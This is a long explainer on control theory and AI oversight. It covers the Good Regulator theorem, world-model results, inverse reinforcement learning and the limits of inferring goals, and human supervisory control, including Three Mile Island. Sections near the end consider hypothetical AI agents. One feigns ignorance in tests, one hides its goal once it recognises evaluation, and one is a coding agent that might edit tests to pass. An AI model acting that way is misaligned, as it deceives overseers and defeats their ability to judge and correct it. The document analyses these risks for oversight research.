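Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it is much weaker than the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They claimed that successful control requires making a model, and thought that the brain, too, must model its environment to keep its owner alive. Engineers do build a simulated copy of the system into a state observer, but a thermostat keeps a room warm with no obvious copy of anything. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations and calls it "notoriously unfriendly to readers".

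### What the 1970 theorem says

The setup resembles Ashby's game on a table. The controlled system is in some state s, the regulator makes a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state, and an optimal regulator makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as small as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulators choose their response by a function h of the state:

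r = h(s)

For the proof, suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Overall, A occurs 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, so the outcome has 0.97 bits of entropy. If the regulator produced A more often in that state, the overall split might become 70 to 30, and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. The regulator was therefore not optimal, so an optimal regulator must produce a single outcome in each state.

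The regulator may still choose at random between responses that have the same outcome, such as by tossing a coin to decide which of two identical heaters to switch on. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Without the random choice, the regulator has one response to each state of the system, which proves the theorem.

For example, the best setting for the earlier three-setting heater is a function of the shortfall, so the heater counts as a model of the room even though it contains nothing about the walls, the weather or how heat spreads. A computer's reset button also counts as a model, because giving the same response in every state is still a function of the state.

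### Objections and a repair

The mathematician John Baez tried to read Conant and Ashby's paper in 2016 and got stuck. A comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* quotes his complaint that they "don't clearly state the hypotheses and conclusion of their theorem". Baez had to guess the core of the theorem and state it himself.

John Wentworth's 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is harsher. Wentworth writes that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". One of his objections is that the proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, so a regulator that merely copied the state to its output would count as a model, even though it had nothing to work out.

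A commenter on the same post objects to entropy as the measure of success, because a result can be reliably bad, like the room that is always at 35 degrees. By that measure, a cleaning crew that stays at home and leaves the streets always filthy would be a better regulator than one that clears them nine nights in ten. Another commenter replies that "good" in the paper only means good at keeping things regular. Wentworth replies that one can define an outcome whose entropy rises as the results get worse, so that minimising entropy gives good results. This answers the mathematical objection, but defining that outcome still requires someone to decide which results are good.

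Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator receives only some data about the system and tries to get the best result on average. Its best action then depends on the data only through the posterior, the probability of each possible state given the data, so it can calculate the posterior and discard the data without doing worse. (A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, also allows chance to affect the outcome.) But this shows only that the regulator behaves like one that estimates the state. A table listing the best action for every possible set of data would behave the same way.

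The second step adds a limited memory. Suppose a day inspector studies a thousand-page log about a valve and leaves a short note for the night operator, who never sees the log. On one day the log might show a 0.7 probability that the valve is leaking, and on another day 0.8. If a repair always costs half as much as a leak, the operator should order one in both cases, so the inspector need only write "repair". But if the cost varies from night to night, the operator may learn that a repair costs three quarters as much as a leak. A repair is then worth ordering at 0.8 but not at 0.7, so the note has to distinguish the two probabilities.

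Wentworth proves that under four conditions the note must contain exactly the posterior:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator has to store what it learns from the first.
- It stores as little as it can.
- The later information can pose enough different problems that any two posteriors call for different decisions in at least one of them.

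This result really is about models, because the note now has to contain the probabilities and has no room for anything else. But it may encode them in any form, so someone without the code might not recognise them.

Commenters on the post applied the argument to neural networks. The training data correspond to the log, the weights to the note, and each new input to the night operator's problem. This comparison makes it plausible that varied training produces weights that contain a lot of information about the world, but doesn't prove it, because training does not find the best possible network or store the least possible information. One commenter also doubts that real training data are varied enough to meet the fourth condition exactly.

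### Cancelling a steady push

Control engineers have a separate result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. The explanatory post *The Internal Model Principle* gives the usual statement, that a feedback regulator must incorporate "a dynamic model of its environment", and adds that every word needs a footnote.

The heated room is an example. When the outdoor temperature fell from 5 to −5, the thermostat with a gain of 9 left the room at 19 degrees instead of 20. It could never remove the last degree, because it supplied extra heat only in response to a shortfall. With no shortfall, it would have gone back to supplying 15 units.

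An integrator avoids this by keeping a running total. Suppose that every hour the controller adds half of the current shortfall to the heat it is already supplying.

| Hour | Heat supplied | Room temperature | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 23.75 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | 25 | 20 | 0 |

Once the shortfall is zero, the controller receives no further sign of the cold, but it has to keep supplying ten extra units. It can do this because its stored total changes only when there is an error. A steady cold spell also stays the same from hour to hour, so the integrator reproduces the behaviour of the disturbance and, in this sense, contains a model of it.

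A different disturbance needs a different model. If the outdoor temperature falls by a degree every hour, this integrator lags and the room stays 2 degrees too cold. A second integrator, which keeps a running total of the first one's output, can reproduce a steady fall and remove the error. To cancel a regular daily cycle, the controller needs a part that oscillates with the same period.

Giulio Ruffini sets out the assumptions in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025). The controlled system and the source of the disturbance must both be linear, with rules that do not change over time. The error must shrink to zero even if the details of the system change slightly. A timer fixed at 25 units would hold the room at 20 in this cold spell, but not if the heater lost a tenth of its power. The integrator would then settle at about 27.8 units. Engineers can prove similar results for nonlinear systems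 only under further conditions.

The demand for zero error matters most. The thermostat with a gain of 9 has no integrator, and most people would be happy with the 19 degrees it maintains. Even the integrator models only how the cold behaves, not the room, and it reaches the right amount of heat by correcting its errors.

Conant and Ashby regarded control that responds only to errors as primitive, because something has to go wrong first. In their example, a cow is placed in a stream of ice-cold air, and a thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces heat in advance. To do this well, the cow's nervous system has to use the right relation between cold on the skin and heat in the muscles, which the integrator does not need.

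### The beliefs of a doorstop

Artificial life researchers have built many simple robots and simulated creatures that perform a task with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile these examples with the claim that every good regulator has a model. Their theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps and needs very few other assumptions, but the model depends partly on how an observer interprets the system.

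The observer decides which pairs of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some set of good pairs is closed, meaning that if the agent and environment start in the set, they never leave it. The observer can then say that an agent in a given state "believes" the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

Suppose a thermostat has only two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree each step when the thermostat is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches off at 21 degrees and on at 19. If it starts on at 19, the thermostat and room cycle through on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat's on state as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and its off state as a belief that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change sensibly with the evidence.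 When the thermostat is on and the sensor reads 21, it switches off, and its new belief includes 21. When the sensor reads 20, it stays on, and its belief is still 19 or 20. The belief does not preserve the exact reading, which the theorem allows.

The general proof works the same way. Because the set is closed, the agent's new state already allows for whatever happens next in the environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute such beliefs to it, along with goals that the beliefs always satisfy.

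Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes and amounts to the view that the door is in one of the positions a working doorstop allows. The theorem also covers a detective, whose beliefs change as clues eliminate suspects. Most robots and animals fall somewhere between these two cases. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always start by building a model.

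This theorem is more careful than the one from 1970, but it makes "every good regulator has a model" true by allowing models that play no part in how the regulator works. Such models, like the beliefs attributed to a doorstop, don't help an engineer predict what a machine will do outside its usual conditions.

### Do general agents contain world models?

AI researchers usually call an agent's internal model of its surroundings a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as still ambiguous, because people use it for learned simulators, video generators and several kinds of predictive model. Two theorems from 2025 use the term, or a similar one, in very different senses.

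Ruffini measures the complexity of a record by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A regulator is good if the world's output has a shorter description with the regulator on than with it off. Call the difference Δ bits. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world, and M is the number of bits it saves. Ruffini proves that, given the record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

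C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant. Every bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit. Ruffini concludes that a successful regulator very probably shares a lot of information with the world.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the limit on individual pairs. A machine might print random digits until it receives a 1, and its regulator might always send a 1. The regulator makes the output very simple but has almost no information about the machine. If the random digits take 1,000 bits to describe, any particular machine of this kind is extremely improbable. But there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such machines, one for each string of digits, and their combined probability is not small. The 1 acts as an off switch, which undermines this theorem much as the reset button made Conant and Ashby's trivial.

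Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make stronger assumptions about the agent. It must be able to pursue many different goals, including ones that take several steps, and perform within a limited margin of the best possible. They prove that anyone who can set such an agent's goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment responds to actions.

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent will press an unreliable button 100 times and must first choose one of two goals, that the button works at most k times or that it works more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If the experimenter varies k and the agent's choice switches at about 70, the button must work about 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter has learnt this from the agent's choices without testing the button.

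The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of an environment whose next state depends only on the present state and the action. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require. Goals that require a hundred times as much planning by this measure therefore reduce the error to a tenth. This follow-up paper also extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

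This is the strongest of the theorems for capable AI, because an agent that can do only one thing doesn't satisfy it. But it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not how the agent produces that behaviour. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, would not call such a table a model. Their example of a system without one is a program that perfectly predicts the next tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves. They also doubt that Conant and Ashby's theorem is useful for neural networks, since its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

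Some researchers look for a model inside the network. By their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, turns its activations into a simplified description of the world. To rule out trivial cases, they also require that the description not be just as easy to read from the input, and that the task not directly ask for it. To show that the network uses the model, researchers have to change the model and see whether the output changes. In a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, for instance, one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed this neuron at zero, and positive text when they fixed it at one.

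These tests are suited to finding out what a particular network does, which no theorem about optimal behaviour can settle. They don't yet cover everything Richens and colleagues mean by a world model, because Li and colleagues consider only how a network represents the present state, not whether it can predict the effects of actions. Li and colleagues also expect a general-purpose system to have at most local models, which work for some inputs and not others. A network trained on the board game Othello, for example, seems to combine such a model with unreliable rules of thumb.

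### Must overseers model the AI?

Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the simplest optimal overseer makes a definite response to each state of the system. Someone who cuts the power whatever the AI is doing meets that description, so the theorem doesn't prove that people must understand an AI system to control it, although the paper's title may suggest that it does. That conclusion would require showing that the right response varies with what is going on inside the AI. The theorem also assumes that the overseer can already see the relevant state, which is usually the hard part.

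The internal model principle is a little more useful to overseers. If an AI grader always gives essays five marks too many, a teacher who adjusts a running correction will end up subtracting five, without knowing why the marks are too high. This fails if the error follows a pattern that the correction can't reproduce, such as extra marks only for essays that mention the grader's maker. Nobody has shown that the errors of AI systems come from a fixed linear source, and a teacher may not need to remove them completely.

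Wentworth's repaired theorem comes closest to a real argument. Suppose a team tests an AI system before its release and writes a short report for the staff who will run it. If the staff will face many different decisions, the report has to include everything the tests revealed that could affect any of them. The missing step is to show that the decisions are that varied. If the staff can only withdraw the system or leave it running, the probability of serious harm may be all they need. Even an ideal report can't make up for uninformative tests, because it contains only what the tests revealed.

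### Will a capable AI model its overseers?

The result of Richens and colleagues is more worrying here because overseers are part of an AI agent's environment. Suppose a coding agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of long tasks, each of which ends with a human reviewer accepting or rejecting the work. Its behaviour must then reflect what the reviewer accepts, and someone could in principle recover that information from its choices.

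We can infer that a capable agent has a model of its overseers only if achieving its goals depends on them. A chess program can be far better than any person without information about the people who might switch it off, because nothing they do affects its moves. Similarly, a coding agent whose work is accepted automatically has no reviewer to learn about. For a given AI system, one would therefore have to check how much its success in training and use has depended on predicting people. Such dependence seems likely for agents that work with people all day.

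Even then, the theorem shows only that the agent can predict what overseers do, for example, that a reviewer will reject code without tests. It doesn't show that the agent represents the overseers' beliefs or wishes, or that it would use its predictions to deceive them. Virgo and colleagues' theorem doesn't show this either, because by its criteria even a doorstop in the overseers' office would have beliefs about them.

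Richens and colleagues work out an agent's model of the world from its behaviour and its goal. They point out that other researchers do the reverse, trying to work out the goal from the behaviour and a model of the world. So in the button experiment, the experimenter has to assume that the agent is trying to reach the goal it chose. An agent that wanted to seem ignorant could switch at 40 instead of 70, and the experimenter would record the wrong probability for the button.

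## Can a machine's goals be inferred from what it does?

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), one of the first papers in cybernetics, tries to define purpose using only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. It calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

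By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose but a clock does not, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose, because its hands don't move toward a final position. The paper calls purposeful behaviour teleological only if negative feedback guides it. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct by sight.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purpose is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they think the concept is too useful to give up. Feedback makes the definition less vague because an observer can test for feedback. If a target ship changes course, a homing torpedo turns but a shell from a gun does not. The turn shows that the torpedo is following something that moves with the ship, but not what that something is.

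### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definitions were far too broad. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal is just as loose. A phone whose battery dies as a train pulls in meets it, because the phone has used its own energy to reach a final condition that coincides with another event, but nobody would say that the phone was aiming at the train.

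Requiring feedback excludes the phone, but it doesn't determine which of a machine's results is its goal. A heater with a thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, keeps the butter soft and stops the pipes from freezing. Taylor suspected that people who name the goal of an inanimate thing are tacitly relying on human purposes. That seems right about the heater, since people call the temperature its goal because they know why someone bought it.

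In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor, who seemed to them to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their earlier paper. *The Things We Do* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism is steering. It makes no difference to the man, who should jump either way. But the example already states the car's goal. From the car's movement alone, the man could not tell in time to jump whether the driver meant to hit him or only to frighten him and brake at the last moment.

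Philosophy of Science printed the criticism, the reply and a rejoinder by Taylor in a single issue in 1950. In the rejoinder, Taylor offered his own definition, which requires the agent to have a desire and a belief that its behaviour will help to satisfy that desire. This is harder to observe, but it allows for mistakes, which the 1943 definition does not obviously do. An agent with a false belief may do something that defeats its own desire.

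### Predicting a pilot without knowing his aims

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes the anti-aircraft predictor as the origin of the 1943 paper. The predictor forecast what a pilot would do from his past track, without using goals, by assuming that he would keep flying in the same general manner.

Wiener had reasons to think this might work. A pilot can't choose his path freely, because too sharp a turn would make him black out or break up the plane, and the controls take time to change the plane's position. He is also under great strain, so he is quite likely to follow his training.

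The method used autocorrelation, which measures how closely a quantity is related to its own earlier values. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, calculated these relations from a recorded flight and used them to weight the last 10 seconds of the track and predict the position 20 seconds later. He openly stated his main assumption, that the statistics are much alike from one flight to another. Whether they are is a question of fact.

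Wiener compared the results with a rule that extends a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds earlier through its present position. If a plane has moved 1,000 yards in the last ten seconds, the rule predicts that it will move another 2,000 in the next 20. A prediction within 40 yards counted as a hit. On the flight that supplied the statistics, Wiener's method scored 43 hits and the straight line 41. On a second flight, still using statistics from the first, his method scored 48 and the straight line 53. He concluded that a prediction method has to work on courses other than the ones used to design it, and that his offered no practical improvement. In January 1943 he tried a version that used statistics from both flights, which scored 72 hits in total against 77 for the straight line.

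Wiener thought the main reason was that a pilot has a considerable chance to change his pattern of flight in 20 seconds, deliberately or not. The officials who circulated his report also saw that enemy pilots would stop flying straight if gunners ever became deadly against planes that did. Anyone who knows that pilots want to survive can predict this change, which can't be inferred from statistics on old flights.

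The predictor also shows how an observer can mistake a designer's goal. Wiener wanted hits, but these were hard to handle mathematically, so he minimised the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. He knew this measure was flawed, because a shell that misses by a mile is no worse than one that misses by 100 yards, yet its squared error is about 310 times as large. On the second flight, his method seemed to reduce the squared error slightly even though it scored fewer hits. Someone who inferred the predictor's goal from its output might have described the machine correctly and still been wrong about what Wiener wanted.

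### The problem in reverse

Engineers usually start with a cost function and look for the control law, the rule for choosing actions, that minimizes it. In 1964 Kalman reversed the problem and asked which cost functions a given control law minimizes.

Take a system in which any error grows at a rate equal to its own size, and a controller that pushes back with k times the error. Suppose the cost at each moment is q times the squared error plus r times the squared effort. The control law can then be optimal only if

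q/r = k² − 2k

If k is 3, the ratio is 3, so the controller acts as if squared error matters three times as much as squared effort. Its behaviour reveals only this ratio, because weights of 30 and 10 lead to the same actions as 3 and 1. If k is 1.5, the controller still stabilises the system, but the ratio is −0.75, which would mean rewarding error. No sensible cost of this form makes that control law optimal. Kalman's question therefore has no answer in some cases, and in larger systems it can have many answers.

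Other engineers tried to infer the goals of people working manual controls from their actions, assuming that the operators were trying to do as well as possible. The answers depend heavily on that assumption.

AI researchers call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward for each state, and the machine learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the policy and describe all the rewards for which it is optimal. The policy is optimal for a reward if, in every state, the observed action leads to at least as much future reward, on average, as any other action would. Oh derives this condition in a set of lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

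Suppose a robot can be in room A or room B, always goes to B and then stays there. Each room gives a fixed reward per step, and rewards count for 10 per cent less with every step of delay. Staying in B forever is worth 10 times B's reward. Spending one step in A and then going to B is worth A's reward plus 9 times B's. The robot's policy is optimal if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

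reward of B ≥ reward of A

If a machine that maximises reward chooses B over A, its choice shows only that the reward for B is at least as high as the reward for A. The rewards could be 0 for A and 1 for B, or 0 and 1,000, or −5 and −4. They could also both be zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, so a zero reward is always consistent with the machine's behaviour.

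Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, B gets a reward of 1 and A gets −1. This rules out the zero solution, but it also implies that the robot dislikes A as much as it likes B, and nobody has seen any evidence of that.

### The torpedo and the decoy

Some of these ambiguities are harmless. The robot still goes to B if its reward for B is 1,000 instead of 1. An ambiguity matters when two goals lead to the same actions in every observed situation but different actions in a new one.

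Suppose engineers find an enemy torpedo that steers towards ships. It might be aiming at the ships themselves, or at the loudest sound in the water.

| Situation | If it aims at the ship | If it aims at the loudest sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ship on the left | Turns left | Turns left |
| Ship on the right | Turns right | Turns right |
| Ship on the left, louder decoy on the right | Turns left | Turns right |

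If the ship is always the loudest thing in the water, no number of runs without a decoy can show whether the torpedo's goal is to reach the ship or the loudest sound. One run with a louder decoy would distinguish the two goals, provided that the torpedo makes no mistakes. If it can make mistakes, a turn towards the decoy fits either goal, because the torpedo may have misidentified the decoy as a ship.

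### Goals or mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. The paper describes an agent as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner may be perfectly rational, forgetful, biased or completely wrong. An observer sees only the policy, which many different pairs of planner and reward can produce.

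A room that always settles at 20 degrees might have a thermostat set to 20 and an accurate thermometer, or a thermostat set to 23 and a thermometer that reads three degrees high. The two setups behave the same in any weather, so watching the room in more situations does not show which one it has.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three explanations are then always close to the simplest possible:

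- The planner ignores its reward and just carries out the policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner is perfectly rational, and the agent gets a reward for doing exactly what the policy says.
- The planner always makes the worst possible choice, and the agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what the policy says.

The proof starts from the fact that running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three explanations consists of that program plus a few fixed instructions, so each is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest possible explanation, however complicated the agent is.

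The second and third explanations attribute opposite desires to the agent, so they can't both be right, and neither is much simpler than the other. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of a person is probably longer than these three, because it has to specify separately what the person wants and how they go wrong, which takes more information than their behaviour contains.

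The theorem proves only that the three absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, whichever that is. The size of the constant also depends on the programming language, and a language with built-in ideas about human psychology could favour sensible explanations. But somebody would have to put those ideas in, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, they can't come from the observations alone.

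### Narrowing it down

People routinely infer one another's goals, usually well enough, by assuming that others are roughly like themselves. Someone who walks into a glass door, for example, probably did not mean to. Researchers can make similar assumptions explicit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent chooses somewhat at random but picks better actions more often, according to a known formula. How often it makes mistakes then indicates how strongly it prefers one action to another. If an agent always chooses B over A, we can conclude only that it likes B at least as much as A. But if it makes a single choice between them with a 73 per cent chance of picking B, and its randomness, λ, is 1, we can conclude that it likes B more by about 1 unit.

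If λ is 2, the same choices imply a difference of 2 units. If the agent systematically chooses the option it likes less, they imply that it prefers A. So the method can measure a preference only after someone has decided how the agent errs, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect.

Even with that decided, one environment is not enough when actions have later consequences. The rewards that fit a policy π are all those of the form

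reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · (average V of the next state)

where s is the state, a is the action, γ is the discount on later rewards, and V can be any function of the state. A robot that prefers the left corridor may like the corridor itself or whatever is at the end of it, and different choices of V correspond to these possibilities. An experimenter can separate them by changing where the corridor leads. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. The constant makes no difference to what the agent does in a task that runs on indefinitely.

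This is a strong argument for testing machines under conditions that the experimenter chooses. But it holds only if the reward stays the same across tests and the agent responds to it honestly. An agent that recognised the tests and wanted to hide its goal would not respond honestly.

The remaining option is to look inside the machine, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only to the policy, and two machines with the same policy can have different parts. Opening the two thermostats will show one dial at 20 and the other at 23. Someone who opens the torpedo and finds only microphones can conclude that it can't distinguish a ship from a good enough decoy. A language model's activations and written reasoning may also contain evidence about its goals, though the activations are unlabeled.

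Even a machine open to inspection needs some interpretation. A thermostat's owner may have set the dial to 23 because he knew that the thermometer read three degrees high. The thermostat's target is then 23 and its thermometer is wrong, but the owner wants the room at 20 and has set the dial correctly for that.

### What the overseer gains

A torpedo's position, speed and rudder angle don't show where it will go after someone drops a decoy, because that depends on what it is following. But an overseer can predict a machine's actions without separating its goals from its mistakes if the competing explanations lead to the same action in every situation that could arise. The difference between goals and mistakes matters when somebody changes the machine. If both thermostats get accurate thermometers, the one set to 20 keeps its room at 20, while the one set to 23 warms its room to 23. Better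 sensors make a torpedo more dangerous if its goal was to hit the ship and it misidentified the decoy, but a torpedo that follows the loudest sound will still chase decoys. AI developers regularly replace their models with more capable ones. If an old model did no harm because it was bad at achieving its goal, a better planner with the same goal could be harmful, and the old model's record would not reveal that risk.

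The same problem arises with a coding agent that has always produced working programs. Its goal may be to write programs that work, or just programs that pass the tests. As long as the tests are good, its record fits both goals equally well. The two goals lead to different behavior when a test is wrong or the agent can edit the tests, so an overseer who wants to know which goal it has should set up such a case where it can do no harm. Even then, the agent might change a test by mistake rather than to get its program to pass.

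Knowing the goal isn't enough to predict every action either. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster knows that the grandmaster is trying to win, and can predict who will win but not what the next move will be.

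## What do human supervisors need to be shown?

An operator who runs an industrial machine usually knows its goal, because the operator or a colleague set it. The operator still has to find out whether the machine is achieving the goal, and what to do if it isn't. Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person sets the goals and monitors a computer that runs the fast control loop. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed its use for underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Some of the work was too deep for divers to do safely, and many of the tasks varied too much to automate completely.

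In an experimental system at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator could program a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If it met strong resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and started again. If it met little resistance, the program ended and the operator took over. The operator didn't have to direct each turn, and a short command needs far less communication than continuous joystick control. But the arm would also meet little resistance if it had lost its grip, so the operator needed to see the nut as well as know the program had finished.

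According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Sheridan gave the supervisor five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Sheridan and William Verplank also ranked ten levels of automation, which differ partly in what the computer tells the person. At the fifth level, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the seventh, it acts and must then report what it did. At the eighth, it reports only if asked, and at the ninth, it decides whether to report.

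### The work that automation leaves behind

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the difficult and unusual cases, and the operator now gets less practice for them.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing back and forth. The skill fades without use, so good operators who have only monitored the process for years may be beginners again when they take over. They then can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. They also take over when something is probably wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

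The operator of an automated plant also knows less about the current state of the process. Bainbridge describes operators of manual plants who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions about it, which is more useful than a list of readings. An operator who has to take over quickly from a computer has no time for this. Like a state observer with a bad first guess, he needs several readings before his estimate is accurate.

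Supervisors cannot reliably catch rare events just by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for such events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect them instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

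Bainbridge's most pessimistic argument concerns decisions that a company gives to a computer because the computer makes them better. The operator can't check them in real time, since he is slower and considers fewer factors. He can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and the company has already decided that his judgement is not good enough. She calls this an "impossible task". It is impossible when the operator can check only the decision, but a result can be much easier to check than to produce. For example, someone who could not have programmed the arm can still see whether the nut is off.

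Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose the heated room's controller has an integrator. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room needs 15 units of heat to stay at 20 degrees, and the heater can supply at most 25. Then the insulation begins to fail, and each day the room needs one more unit. For ten days the temperature stays close to 20 while the heater's output climbs to 25. After that the room cools because the heater is already at its maximum. A supervisor who sees only the temperature gets no useful warning, but one who also sees the heater's output could notice the trend within days.

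Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual changes and to make their own failures obvious. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap and simple. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at intervening.

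### Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps feeding water to a reactor's steam generators stopped. The water that cooled the reactor core heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let out the excess pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Both responses were as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The account reproduced in Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* says that it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, draining the cooling water.

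A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Wiener's railway signalman would have had the same problem if his telltales had shown the position of his levers instead of the switches. The commission noted that the company had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year before the accident.

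Two other indications misled them in similar ways.

| What the operators saw | What it suggested | What was happening | What would have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light for the relief valve | The valve had closed | The valve was stuck open | A sensor for the valve's actual position |
| Emergency feedwater pumps running | Water was reaching the steam generators | A closed valve blocked each line | The lights for those valves, one of them hidden by a maintenance tag |
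| A high water level in the pressuriser | The cooling system was too full | The system was losing water | A comparison of the water's pressure and temperature |

The third mistake did the most damage. The pressuriser is a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. Its water level normally shows how full the whole system is. But the stuck valve was at its top, so water rose towards the opening, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed more water into the tank. The gauge still measured the tank's level correctly, but that level no longer showed whether there was enough water around the core.

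High-pressure pumps had started automatically and could add about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill up, and they cut the flow to less than 100. Over the first 100 minutes the system lost an average of about 320 gallons a minute, much more than the pumps were replacing. Parts of the core were uncovered for long periods and were severely damaged. The commission concluded that the pumps would have prevented this, even with the valve open, if the operators had left them alone.

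The control room had enough instruments to reveal the problem. Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure falls, from nearly 650°F at the plant's normal 2,155 pounds per square inch to about 555°F at half that pressure. The operators could have worked out from the pressure and temperature gauges that the cooling water was boiling. They understood the general principle but had no specific training in the dangers of such boiling. The pipe below the relief valve was also unusually hot, which they attributed to a leak they already knew about.

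They had to find these clues among more than 100 alarms, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one operator, Craig Faust, told the commission. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The printer that listed the alarms fell far behind events and then jammed. The reactor's supplier had left a data recorder at the plant after start-up, and although it didn't help the operators, it preserved a great deal of information for the investigators.

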